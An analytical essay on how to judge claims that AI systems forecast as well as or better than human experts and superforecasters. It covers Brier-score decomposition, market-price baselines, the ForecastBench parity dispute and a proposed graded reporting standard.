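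Alur and colleagues ran a simpler version, looking for the mixture of their system's forecast and the market price that gave the lowest Brier score. On 1,610 questions from liquid prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106. The system had lost to the market but still seemed to add something to it. (The questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so there is less independent evidence than the total suggests.)

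A forecast can get a positive weight in such a mixture without containing any information about individual cases. If we mix the expert's uncorrected probabilities from the worked example with the constant 20%, the best mixture gives the constant a weight of 70%. It scores 0.150, better than either forecast alone, because the constant pulls the expert's probabilities down towards the truth. If we recalibrate the expert first, the constant's best weight falls to zero. This is another reason to recalibrate both sides before testing for added information.

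### Prediction markets

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the questions, with no news or prices. The paper divided the questions into those that resolved by the end of 2024 and those that resolved from mid-2025 on, and compared the models with the base rate in each period.

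In the later period, a forecast of the base rate for every question scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11% to 15% over the base rate. Of two older Qwen models, the larger was not significantly better than the base rate and the smaller was worse.

The decomposition for Claude Opus shows why the raw score can mislead:

| Claude Opus | Earlier questions | Later questions |
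|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions even though its resolution was almost 30% lower, because it was better calibrated and the mix of outcomes was more lopsided. We would expect this drop in resolution if Opus had partly remembered the answers to the earlier questions.

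Opus had no evidence about current events, so the remaining 0.034 doesn't show that it read any. It could have used the wording of the question and general knowledge, such as how rarely a currency doubles in value within a month. The baseline also used a single rate for each period across nine subject areas, so some of the resolution may reflect differences between subjects.

Li and colleagues found that the Claude models tended to make the same errors on the later questions. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.75, up from 0.53 on the earlier questions. They interpret this as a shared habit of staying near the base rate. Two forecasters who always state the base rate would have perfectly correlated errors, but so would two who draw the same conclusions from the same knowledge.

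For *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned over two weeks in September 2026 for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They later gave one service's results to four models, hiding the market prices, and scored the models' forecasts on the 144 questions that had been settled. On the last forecast before each event, the models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 and the market scored 0.176. Without search results, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%.

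The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market and spread just as widely between high and low probabilities, but its resolution was only about half the market's. The models were worse than the traders at selecting which questions to give confident forecasts on. A calibration chart alone would not have shown this difference.

Combining the models' forecasts with the market price also didn't improve on the market price alone, which had a Brier score of 0.176. Tao and colleagues gave the models' average a weight of 50%, which scored 0.189, and 20%, which scored 0.179. Because the Brier score of a mixture is a quadratic function of the weight, these three scores imply that no positive weight would have improved on the market's score. Alur and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their system could choose its own searches.

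Resolution depends on what evidence a forecaster has as well as how well it reads that evidence, so lower resolution does not necessarily mean worse reading. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge that was given the outcomes examine 111 forecasts that were much worse than the market's. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the models' evidence as to misreading. The models also clearly misread some evidence. For example, one question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three models put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

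Switching to another search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models. Traders could use any source, so the market's higher resolution is not evidence that they would read the same pages better than the models.

### Bias, information and noise

A judge who lacks information and one who has it but uses it inconsistently both have low resolution, so Murphy's decomposition does not distinguish between them. Goldberg's psychologists were partly in the second group, as their pooled ratings showed.

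*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed an alternative that separates the two. Its statistical model assumes that each event happens if a hidden quantity is high enough, and that a forecaster's judgment is an imperfect reading of that quantity. Bias is how much too high or too low the readings are on average. Information is the part of their variation that follows the hidden quantity, and noise is the part unrelated to it.

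They applied the model to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Organizers had improved accuracy by training people in probability, putting them in teams and identifying the best forecasters. According to the abstract of *Bias, Information, Noise*, reducing noise played a "surprisingly consistent role" in all three. *Want better forecasting?*, from Good Judgment, a company that one of the researchers co-founded, reports that low noise was also the greatest advantage its elite "superforecasters" had over ordinary forecasters.

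Tests of added information need to account for noise, because averaging two forecasts reduces it even if both forecasters know exactly the same things. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. An evaluator who finds that a model improves a doctor's forecasts should therefore check whether a second doctor would improve them just as much.

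Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used the model to compare AI forecasters. They trained the same language model to forecast news events under several scoring rules and tested it on 965 new questions. Two of the trained versions had almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement, as a share of the untrained model's estimated Brier score:

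| Rule used in training | Brier score | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The second version gained almost three times as much information as the first, a difference that can't be seen from the Brier scores alone. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times under each rule, the versions trained with the logarithmic rule had a slightly better average Brier score, but the Brier-trained versions still had more information.

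In both versions, more than half of the improvement came from less bias. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", and training shifted the forecasts towards lower probabilities. Much of what the models learned was probably a base rate, namely that most such questions resolve "no".

These percentages depend on the assumptions about the hidden quantity. For the trained models, the sum of the three contributions differed from the observed improvement by one or two percentage points. That error is not much smaller than the 2.4-point difference in information between the two versions, so the repeated training runs are important support for that difference.

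### What can distort the decomposition

Murphy's formula is exact only when every case in a group has the same stated probability. Real forecasts take many values, so evaluators usually put them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the results depend on the bins. Suppose a system screens for a rare disease and gives some patients 1% and others 9%. If both probabilities are correct, the system has found a ninefold difference in risk, but with ten bins of equal width, all the patients fall into the first bin and the resolution is zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases would reveal this difference, and so would reporting AUC as well.

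Narrow bins create the opposite problem. If every case has a bin to itself, the observed rate in each bin is either 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum even if the forecasts are random numbers. More generally, a judge with no information will have an average resolution of about

(number of bins − 1) × uncertainty ÷ number of cases

With ten bins, 100 cases and a base rate of 20%, chance alone would produce a resolution of 0.014, more than half of what the expert in the worked example achieved by examining the cases. Even the 144 questions in ForecastGym would produce about 0.016 by chance with ten bins, if each counted once. An evaluator can estimate this effect by shuffling the outcomes many times and averaging the resolution across the shuffles, and can then subtract that average from the real result.

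Resolution can also come from subgroup base rates. The model that knew only which clinic each patient attended has a resolution of 0.04 across the two clinics and zero within each, so evaluators should run the decomposition within subgroups too.

Other prior knowledge is harder to remove this way. Igoe and colleagues' trained classifier had its highest resolution, 0.105, on hypotheses about genetic variants and human traits. But it already gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% for these hypotheses before it saw any experimental results, and 16 results raised this by only 5 percentage points. On hypotheses about which genes cancer cells need, its resolution was lower, at 0.086, but the evidence raised its probability for the correct answer by 18 points, from near 50%. The evaluator therefore needs to compare resolution with and without the evidence, which combines the decomposition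 with ablation.

Perhaps the most common mistake is to treat good calibration as insight. The best-calibrated forecaster in Igoe and colleagues' table is one that always answers 50%. They also trained classifiers on two of their three fields and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three fields produced, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. On the genetic hypotheses, the Brier score improved from 0.351 to 0.299 while resolution fell from 0.012 to 0.005. Igoe and colleagues suggest that calibration may have carried over because half of the hypotheses in each field were true. If so, the classifiers had largely learned the base rate that the fields shared.

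### Whether calibration should count

Correcting the expert's probabilities before comparing them with the model's may seem unfair. Knowing how confident to be is part of good judgment, and people who consult an expert have to act on the uncorrected probabilities.

Suppose that in the worked example treatment is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 25% chance of having the disease, so that three unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one necessary treatment does good. The expert's stated probabilities are all above 25%, so a hospital that followed them would treat all 100 patients. The 80 unnecessary treatments would do as much harm as almost 27 necessary ones do good, but only 20 patients are ill, so the net loss would be equivalent to about 7 necessary treatments. A hospital that followed the model would treat nobody, for a net gain of zero. If the expert's probabilities were recalibrated,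 the hospital would treat 40 patients, 16 of them ill, for a net gain of 8. The model therefore gives better advice than the expert until the expert's probabilities are recalibrated, even though it uses no information about individual patients.

Calibration should therefore count towards a claim that a system makes better decisions, but not towards a claim that it draws more information from each case. An evaluator can report the uncorrected Brier score, which includes calibration, alongside the recalibrated one.

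Recalibration is also not always possible, because it needs past forecasts with known outcomes. Igoe and colleagues warn that it is unavailable for a new kind of experiment and may fail if the population changes. Someone forecasting an unprecedented political crisis has no record of similar forecasts to use, so being well calibrated from the start is an advantage.

Where past outcomes are available, though, poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Two numbers were enough to correct the expert, but no such correction can help a model that gives every case 20%, because its answers don't distinguish one case from another.

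## A claim examined: AI systems and superforecasters

Forecasting suits these checks well because the outcomes are public and a market price often shows what anyone could have known without doing research. How well AI systems forecast compared with the best humans is also currently disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. About a week later Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied that the comparison was unfair.

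### How ForecastBench works

The claim rests on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues describe it in detail in *ForecastBench* (2025). Every two weeks, AI systems receive a new set of yes-or-no questions about the future, so they cannot have memorized the answers. Each set now has 500 questions, drawn equally from two kinds of source.

A program writes the "dataset questions" by filling in templates from public data series. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute supplies the site's crowd forecast with these questions, which we will call the price. The price dates from ten days before the forecasts are due.

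The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI score was 0.122 with access to the prices and 0.136 without.

The superforecasters have not taken part since, so today's systems answer different questions from the ones they did. To compare them, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the price on the day the forecasts were due, which gives

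adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market.

### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested whether systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI were each exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy. However, a small enough test would fail to rule it out for almost any two forecasters, so high p-values alone are weak evidence of parity.

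The institute warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and said the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

It also said that dataset questions may favour AI because they involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. A useful baseline would be a simple program that bases its forecasts on how often each data series rose over similar periods in the past. If that program also beat the superforecasters, the AI entries' lead would be weak evidence of good judgment.

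AI developers have also had more chance to prepare. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, points out that the dataset question types and their sources are now public, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024.

The institute therefore gave more weight to the market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, the first time an AI system had done so.

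### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. It also says that the superforecasters did little updating and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals.

The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that halfway through the nine days, they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them. But an average of only eight people answered each question, and Good Judgment says that even its basic projects typically use 16 or more.

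A more serious problem is that the baseline dates from 2024. The difficulty adjustment works only if beating the market by a given amount was as hard then as it is now. If prices have since become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the adjustment is unfair to AI. It may be unfair to the superforecasters if the markets have added many thinly traded questions. A 2024 baseline also cannot show how well superforecasters could do today with AI tools.

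Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the price, citing evidence from the institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. This shows that a system can do well on ForecastBench by copying, but GPT-4.5 is not one of the systems in the July claim, so it doesn't show that Cassi's system copied.

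Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. In its explanation for one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so we would expect it to match the market.

According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but that difference improves the Brier score on a single question by less than 0.01, and the higher forecast could reflect overconfidence as easily as insight. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the claim, since its business depends on demand for human forecasts.

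### What repeating the price would score

Neither side had said how well a forecaster would do by just repeating the price. In August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated this in *The Copier Line*, using ForecastBench's published data and scoring code.

ForecastBench reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

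Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. To put an adjusted score on this scale, the institute first adds back the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, and so an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3.

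However, forecasters saw an older price. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to the market's average gives an index of 70.93 for a forecaster that only repeats the price in the prompt.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
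| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Institute's baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Institute's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |

The figures for the baseline models are medians. The institute ran these models on the same questions with and without the price, which is in effect an ablation. The models did barely better without the price than always answering 50%. When given the price, they did worse than they would have by simply repeating it, so on balance their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate.

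This shows how misleading a score can be when the prompt contains a strong forecast, though it provides little evidence about Cassi's system, which searches for current information. A model could score 68, well above 50, and still worsen the forecasts of someone who already knew the price. On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than 70.93.

The index figures in the table follow from the inputs that Dominus gives. But scores from different dates are not comparable, because the institute adds the market's average Brier score to everyone's adjusted score. Good Judgment's April article gave the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market's average Brier score had risen by more than a third.

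### Correcting for 527 entrants

Dominus also compared each entry directly with the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

Dominus describes the market's forecast here as the price the entrants saw, but the test uses adjusted scores, which are based on the newer price from the due date. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they were given.

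The correction is necessary because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 could have been neither better nor worse than the market. We would expect about two of those 90 to look significantly better by chance, and two entries did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). The next lowest p-value was 0.035. With 527 tests, Dominus's method would require a p-value of about 0.0001 for a single entry to count as significant on its own.

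Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who predicted this problem in a survey about the benchmark: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Dominus argues that the two low p-values don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it topped the leaderboard, presumably based on many of the same questions. If 90 independent entries had no real advantage over the market, the best of them would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time.

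Pure luck is a less likely explanation because Cassi's bot came sixth of 173 in a spring 2026 tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran on a different set of questions.

The reanalysis also shows how imprecise the comparison with superforecasters is. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, a difference of 0.0047 in Cassi's favour. The intervals that Dominus reports for the two scores imply a margin of error of about ±0.024 on that difference, so Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. For comparison, the superforecasters' lead over the market was only 0.017.

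More AI forecasts won't reduce this uncertainty much, because the superforecasters' score is based on just 57 settled market questions. Differences in the kinds of question seem to matter less. When Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' results to match the mix of prices in the full set, their score changed from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Why a similar forecast may not be a copy

Dominus examined forecast sets and found 77 with a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. For one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. These systems may have copied the prices, but the figures alone don't prove it.

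Correlations with market prices are naturally high when many questions are nearly settled, and half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%. Suppose half of a set of questions are priced at 10% and half at 90%, and a forecaster is always five points above or below the price, at random. The correlation between the forecasts and the prices would be 0.992, even though no forecast matched the price.

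Agreement to within half a point is stronger evidence, but two forecasters who read the same news may both conclude that an event has a 1% chance. A system may also start from the market price, look for reasons to change it and find none. The superforecasters, who saw the prices too, sometimes did this. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Cassi has said that its system uses market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe an earlier version that made its own forecast and then compared it with the market price. If the two were far apart, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Part of the system's accuracy therefore comes from the market, but copying prices cannot explain how it did better than the market.

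A system might beat a forecasting site's prices without reading the evidence. If the prices are systematically too high, it can beat them by lowering every one, without knowing anything about the individual questions. It could also look up the same question on a market with more traders. To check for both, an evaluator could recalibrate the site's price on earlier questions, average it with prices from other sites, and use the result as the baseline.

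### Information beyond the price

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, used 25 rounds of ForecastBench to measure how much better the market price and a forecast together predicted outcomes than the price alone did (*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, 2026). The improvement is measured in nats, and a gain of 0.09 nats means giving about 9% more probability, on average, to what happened.

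The institute's standard runs of leading models added about 0.001 nats, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters added about 0.09. On the 56 questions that both groups answered in July 2024, the gap was 0.087, but the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Some of the gap probably comes from newer information. Vaticinus Research appears to have used the price in the prompt, which was ten days old when the forecasts were due. On the superforecasters' questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.131. On almost the same questions, Dominus gives 0.100 for the newer price and 0.083 for the superforecasters. By these figures, anyone who looked up the latest price could have achieved nearly two-thirds of the superforecasters' improvement over the old price. The superforecasters could follow the news during those ten days, while most of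 the standard model runs could not.

Systems that outside teams submitted, many of which can search the web, are a better comparison. They added 0.004 nats on average, but almost nothing when their best round is excluded. The analysis does not give a separate figure for Cassi's system. In other research, Alur and colleagues' system added information to market prices, but the average of the models in ForecastGym did not.

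### Comparisons with current human forecasters

Metaculus avoids the ageing baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament in its FutureEval series. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of a team of the ten best bots. It chose the team by the bots' results on other questions, so that no bot could be selected for lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison.

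Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest tournament on 1 December. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The table adds the earlier results from Metaculus, with negative scores meaning that the professionals did better:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
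| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935, which does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The summer result is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. But it rules out a gap as large as those in 2025, so the bots have clearly caught up a great deal.

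This is better evidence for parity than ForecastBench provides, because both sides answered the same questions in the same months. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Pooling seems to help the bots only while the team is small, since all 274 bots together scored −12.1 against the professionals.

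Bots also did well in another Metaculus competition, the summer Metaculus Cup. In August, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that bots held five of the top ten places.

Even when the professionals' forecasts are hidden, a bot can still look up a market price elsewhere. The scores also don't show how much the bots relied on base rates. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice about base rates, and a bot that followed it would do fairly well on many questions without reading any news. The same prompt includes a long summary of recent news, so Metaculus could measure how much the news affects the scores by running the bots again without the summary.

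The Forecasting Research Institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Trading records

Trading profits could be stronger evidence than a leaderboard, because a trader who only agrees with the market price has no reason to expect a profit. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one start-up founder says an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but allows that the second result could be luck.

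These are the founders' own accounts, and founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it. Turning $35 into $2 million means doubling it almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks. Growth that fast requires large bets relative to the money available, so a few lucky outcomes could have made a big difference.

Even a real and lasting profit might not come from better judgment. A program can make money by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, or by buying on one market and selling at a higher price on another. To use a trading record to show that a system reads the evidence, an evaluator would need every trade from every account the company ran, including closed accounts, and the prices available when the system made each forecast. The profits should also remain if the evaluator assumes each trade happened an hour later, when speed would no longer help.

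### Which claim the record supports

The evidence supports a version of the most modest claim, which is about the quality of decisions in one population. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions like those in ForecastBench and FutureEval. This tie does not justify the word "superhuman", but it is a remarkable change from 2025. It may be enough for someone who needs hundreds of forecasts a day and cannot hire superforecasters.

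The evidence does not show that AI systems draw more information from each question than superforecasters do. Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably both use information that the market price doesn't reflect, and the difference between their leads over the market is much smaller than its margin of error. A direct test would give both sides the same new questions and news but no market prices, and then measure how much information each side's forecasts add to the other's.

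There is even less evidence about how the systems would do on other kinds of questions. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and many such questions have no market price. Without a price, the institute's baseline models lost almost all of their advantage over a constant forecast of 50%. Cassi's system seems to depend much less on the price. Removing the step that compares its forecast with the price worsened the earlier version's Brier score by only about 0.01, although its searches may have found market prices anyway.

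## What a claim of superhuman judgment should report

Much of the argument over ForecastBench was about figures that could have accompanied the original claim, such as the score for repeating the market price. Readers could check such claims more easily if each came with a standard set of results.

The standard below is a proposal that no organization has adopted. It requires more evidence for more ambitious claims, so a company that claims only that its system makes better decisions in one population doesn't have to prove that the system reads the evidence.

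### A standard graded by claim

| Claim | What the evaluator reports | What the results must show |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes better decisions than experts in this population | The population and its base rate; the score of the best prior-only baseline; the cost of each kind of error; the score of experts who knew the base rate | At those costs, the system does better than both the baseline and the experts |
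| It draws more information from each case than experts do | All of the above, plus the score with the evidence withheld; discrimination within subgroups; both sides' scores after recalibration | The system's score falls without the evidence, and it still leads the experts within subgroups and after recalibration |
| Its advantage holds elsewhere | All of the above, plus results at other base rates and on altered cases | The lead remains at every base rate the claim covers, and the answers change when a decisive fact does |

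If a company wants to claim that its system makes better decisions in several places, but not that it reads cases better than experts do, it can skip the middle row and repeat the top row in each new population.

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should settle the case evidence, the baselines, and the weight given to each kind of error. If users disagree about the weights, the evaluator can report the range of weights over which the system does best, as we did for Finley's tornado warnings.

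Experts should judge the altered cases too. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. The new versions described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, but had the same correct answers. Average accuracy across six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, though the breakdown by subject implies a larger fall of 11.5 points. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the fall to reliance on familiar wording, but indirect questions are also harder to understand. If people had answered both versions and their accuracy had fallen as much, the result would not count against the models.

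### The form filled in

The system from the screening example answers "no" for everyone and is right 90% of the time. Its form would look like this, with the expert alongside:

| Item | System that always answers "no" | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 people, 10% ill | Same people |
| Accuracy | 90% | 83.5% as tested; 91.4% with the best threshold for this base rate |
| Accuracy of the best prior-only baseline | 90% | 90% |
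| True cases found, minus one for every nine false alarms | 0 | 55 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| The same, with the examination withheld | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| AUC (one clinic, no subgroups) | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Accuracy where half the patients are ill | 50% | 77.5% |
| "Yes" answers for ill patients, before and after swapping in a healthy person's examination | 0%, then 0% | 70%, then 15% |

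None of the three claims is justified for this system. It fails the top row because it is the same rule as the prior-only baseline and so only matches it. It also does worse than the expert if the expert adjusts fully to the base rate, or if a missed case is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

The system's lead over the expert as tested is nevertheless statistically significant. The system alone is right about 135 people and the expert alone about 70, so the lead is 6.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The significance test shows that the lead would probably recur with similar patients, but it doesn't show whether the system used the evidence about each patient.

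The company could truthfully say that, where 10% of people are ill, its system makes fewer mistakes than an expert who hasn't adjusted to that rate. It would also have to say that a rule that ignores all information about the patients does equally well.

### How many cases

When a system and an expert judge the same cases, only the cases on which exactly one of them is right show who is more accurate. The number of cases needed is therefore

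n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² ÷ d²

where D is the share of cases on which exactly one is right and d is the true difference in accuracy. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means accepting a one-in-20 chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that is real.

Suppose the system is 5 percentage points more accurate than the expert, and only one of them is right in 20% of cases. The formula gives (0.877 + 0.374)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 625 cases. Only the system would be right in about 78 of these, and only the expert in about 47. If they judged separate sets of cases, with accuracies of 85% and 80%, each would need about 900 cases.

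| True difference in accuracy | Exactly one is right on 20% of cases | Exactly one is right on 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,920 | 7,850 |
| 5 points | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 155 | 310 |

Many of the studies described earlier were much smaller. With 110 patients, as in the study of rare diseases, a test could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 12 percentage points or more, even if one side was right and the other wrong on just 20% of cases.

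A better reader of the evidence may also have only a small lead in accuracy when the outcome is rare. Suppose a system's ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones, measured by d′, is 2.0 and an expert's is 1.56, and both use the threshold that maximizes accuracy at the base rate. If 10% of patients are ill, the system is 93.0% accurate and the expert 91.4%. If half are ill, the figures are 84.1% and 78.2%. If the two make their errors independently among the ill and among the healthy, detecting the difference would take about 2,250 cases at the 10% base rate but only about 690 in a balanced test.

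Running the system repeatedly on the same cases does not make up for having too few cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of 70 scientific computing tasks. The evaluators ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each task, but standard errors were still 3.5 to 4.5 points. Models solved most tasks either nearly always or hardly ever, so most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the test. The choice of experts also adds uncertainty. If only one expert took part, the result may reflect that person's ability more than that of experts in general, so the evaluator should resample both experts and cases when calculating the interval.

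The more models an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one will beat the experts by chance. If 20 models were all exactly as accurate as the experts, and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one differed significantly from the experts at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of models, so that each needs a p-value below 0.0025. This raises the number of cases needed from 625 to about 1,190. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick the best model on one set of cases and test only that model on a separate set.

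A claim of equality needs a confidence interval too. If there are 625 cases, and only the AI or only the human judge is right in 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 3.5 points. An evaluator who decided in advance to count a gap of less than 5 points as parity could then claim parity only if the observed difference were below about 1.5 points.

### What existing checklists cover

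Medicine already has detailed reporting standards for AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist, based on consultation with more than 240 people. STREAM, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is closer to what AI developers publish.

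| Result in the proposed standard | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and base rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prior-only baseline | No | No | No |
| Costs of errors | Partly, through measures of clinical usefulness | Partly, through the reasons for a cut-off | No |
| Human baseline | No | No | Yes, but not whether people knew the base rate |
| Score with evidence withheld | No | No | Partly, as an "ablation" |
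| Results within subgroups | Yes | If analysed | No |
| Recalibrated scores | If the researchers recalibrated | No | No |
| Results in other populations | If examined | Partly | No |
| Altered cases | No | No | Partly, as an "alternative testing condition" |
| Intervals or another measure of uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The medical checklists are most useful for describing the population, which AI developers often leave vague. STARD-AI also has an item for a table comparing the test's results with the true diagnoses, from which a reader can work out the sensitivity and specificity and recalculate the accuracy at any base rate. Neither checklist has an item on comparing the system with doctors, probably because they are mainly meant to show how well a model or test works.

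*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers human comparisons in more detail, including how the evaluators recruited people and how the people's test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another comparison, which could be a prior-only baseline. The paper's item on ablations does not specify what to remove, so a developer could satisfy it by removing the model's search tool and leaving the case evidence in place.

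Wei and colleagues' checklist is the most specialized of these standards. It covers the design, execution and reporting of human baselines, so an evaluator could use it for the human part of the form. For the other parts, the evaluator would still need a baseline that doesn't use the evidence and a run of the system with the evidence withheld.

A newer scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), includes an analysis plan made before the test, a pilot to calibrate baselines, and controls for contamination and "gameability". A test that a system can pass without the evidence is easy to game, so a developer could report the system's score with the evidence withheld under the gameability controls.

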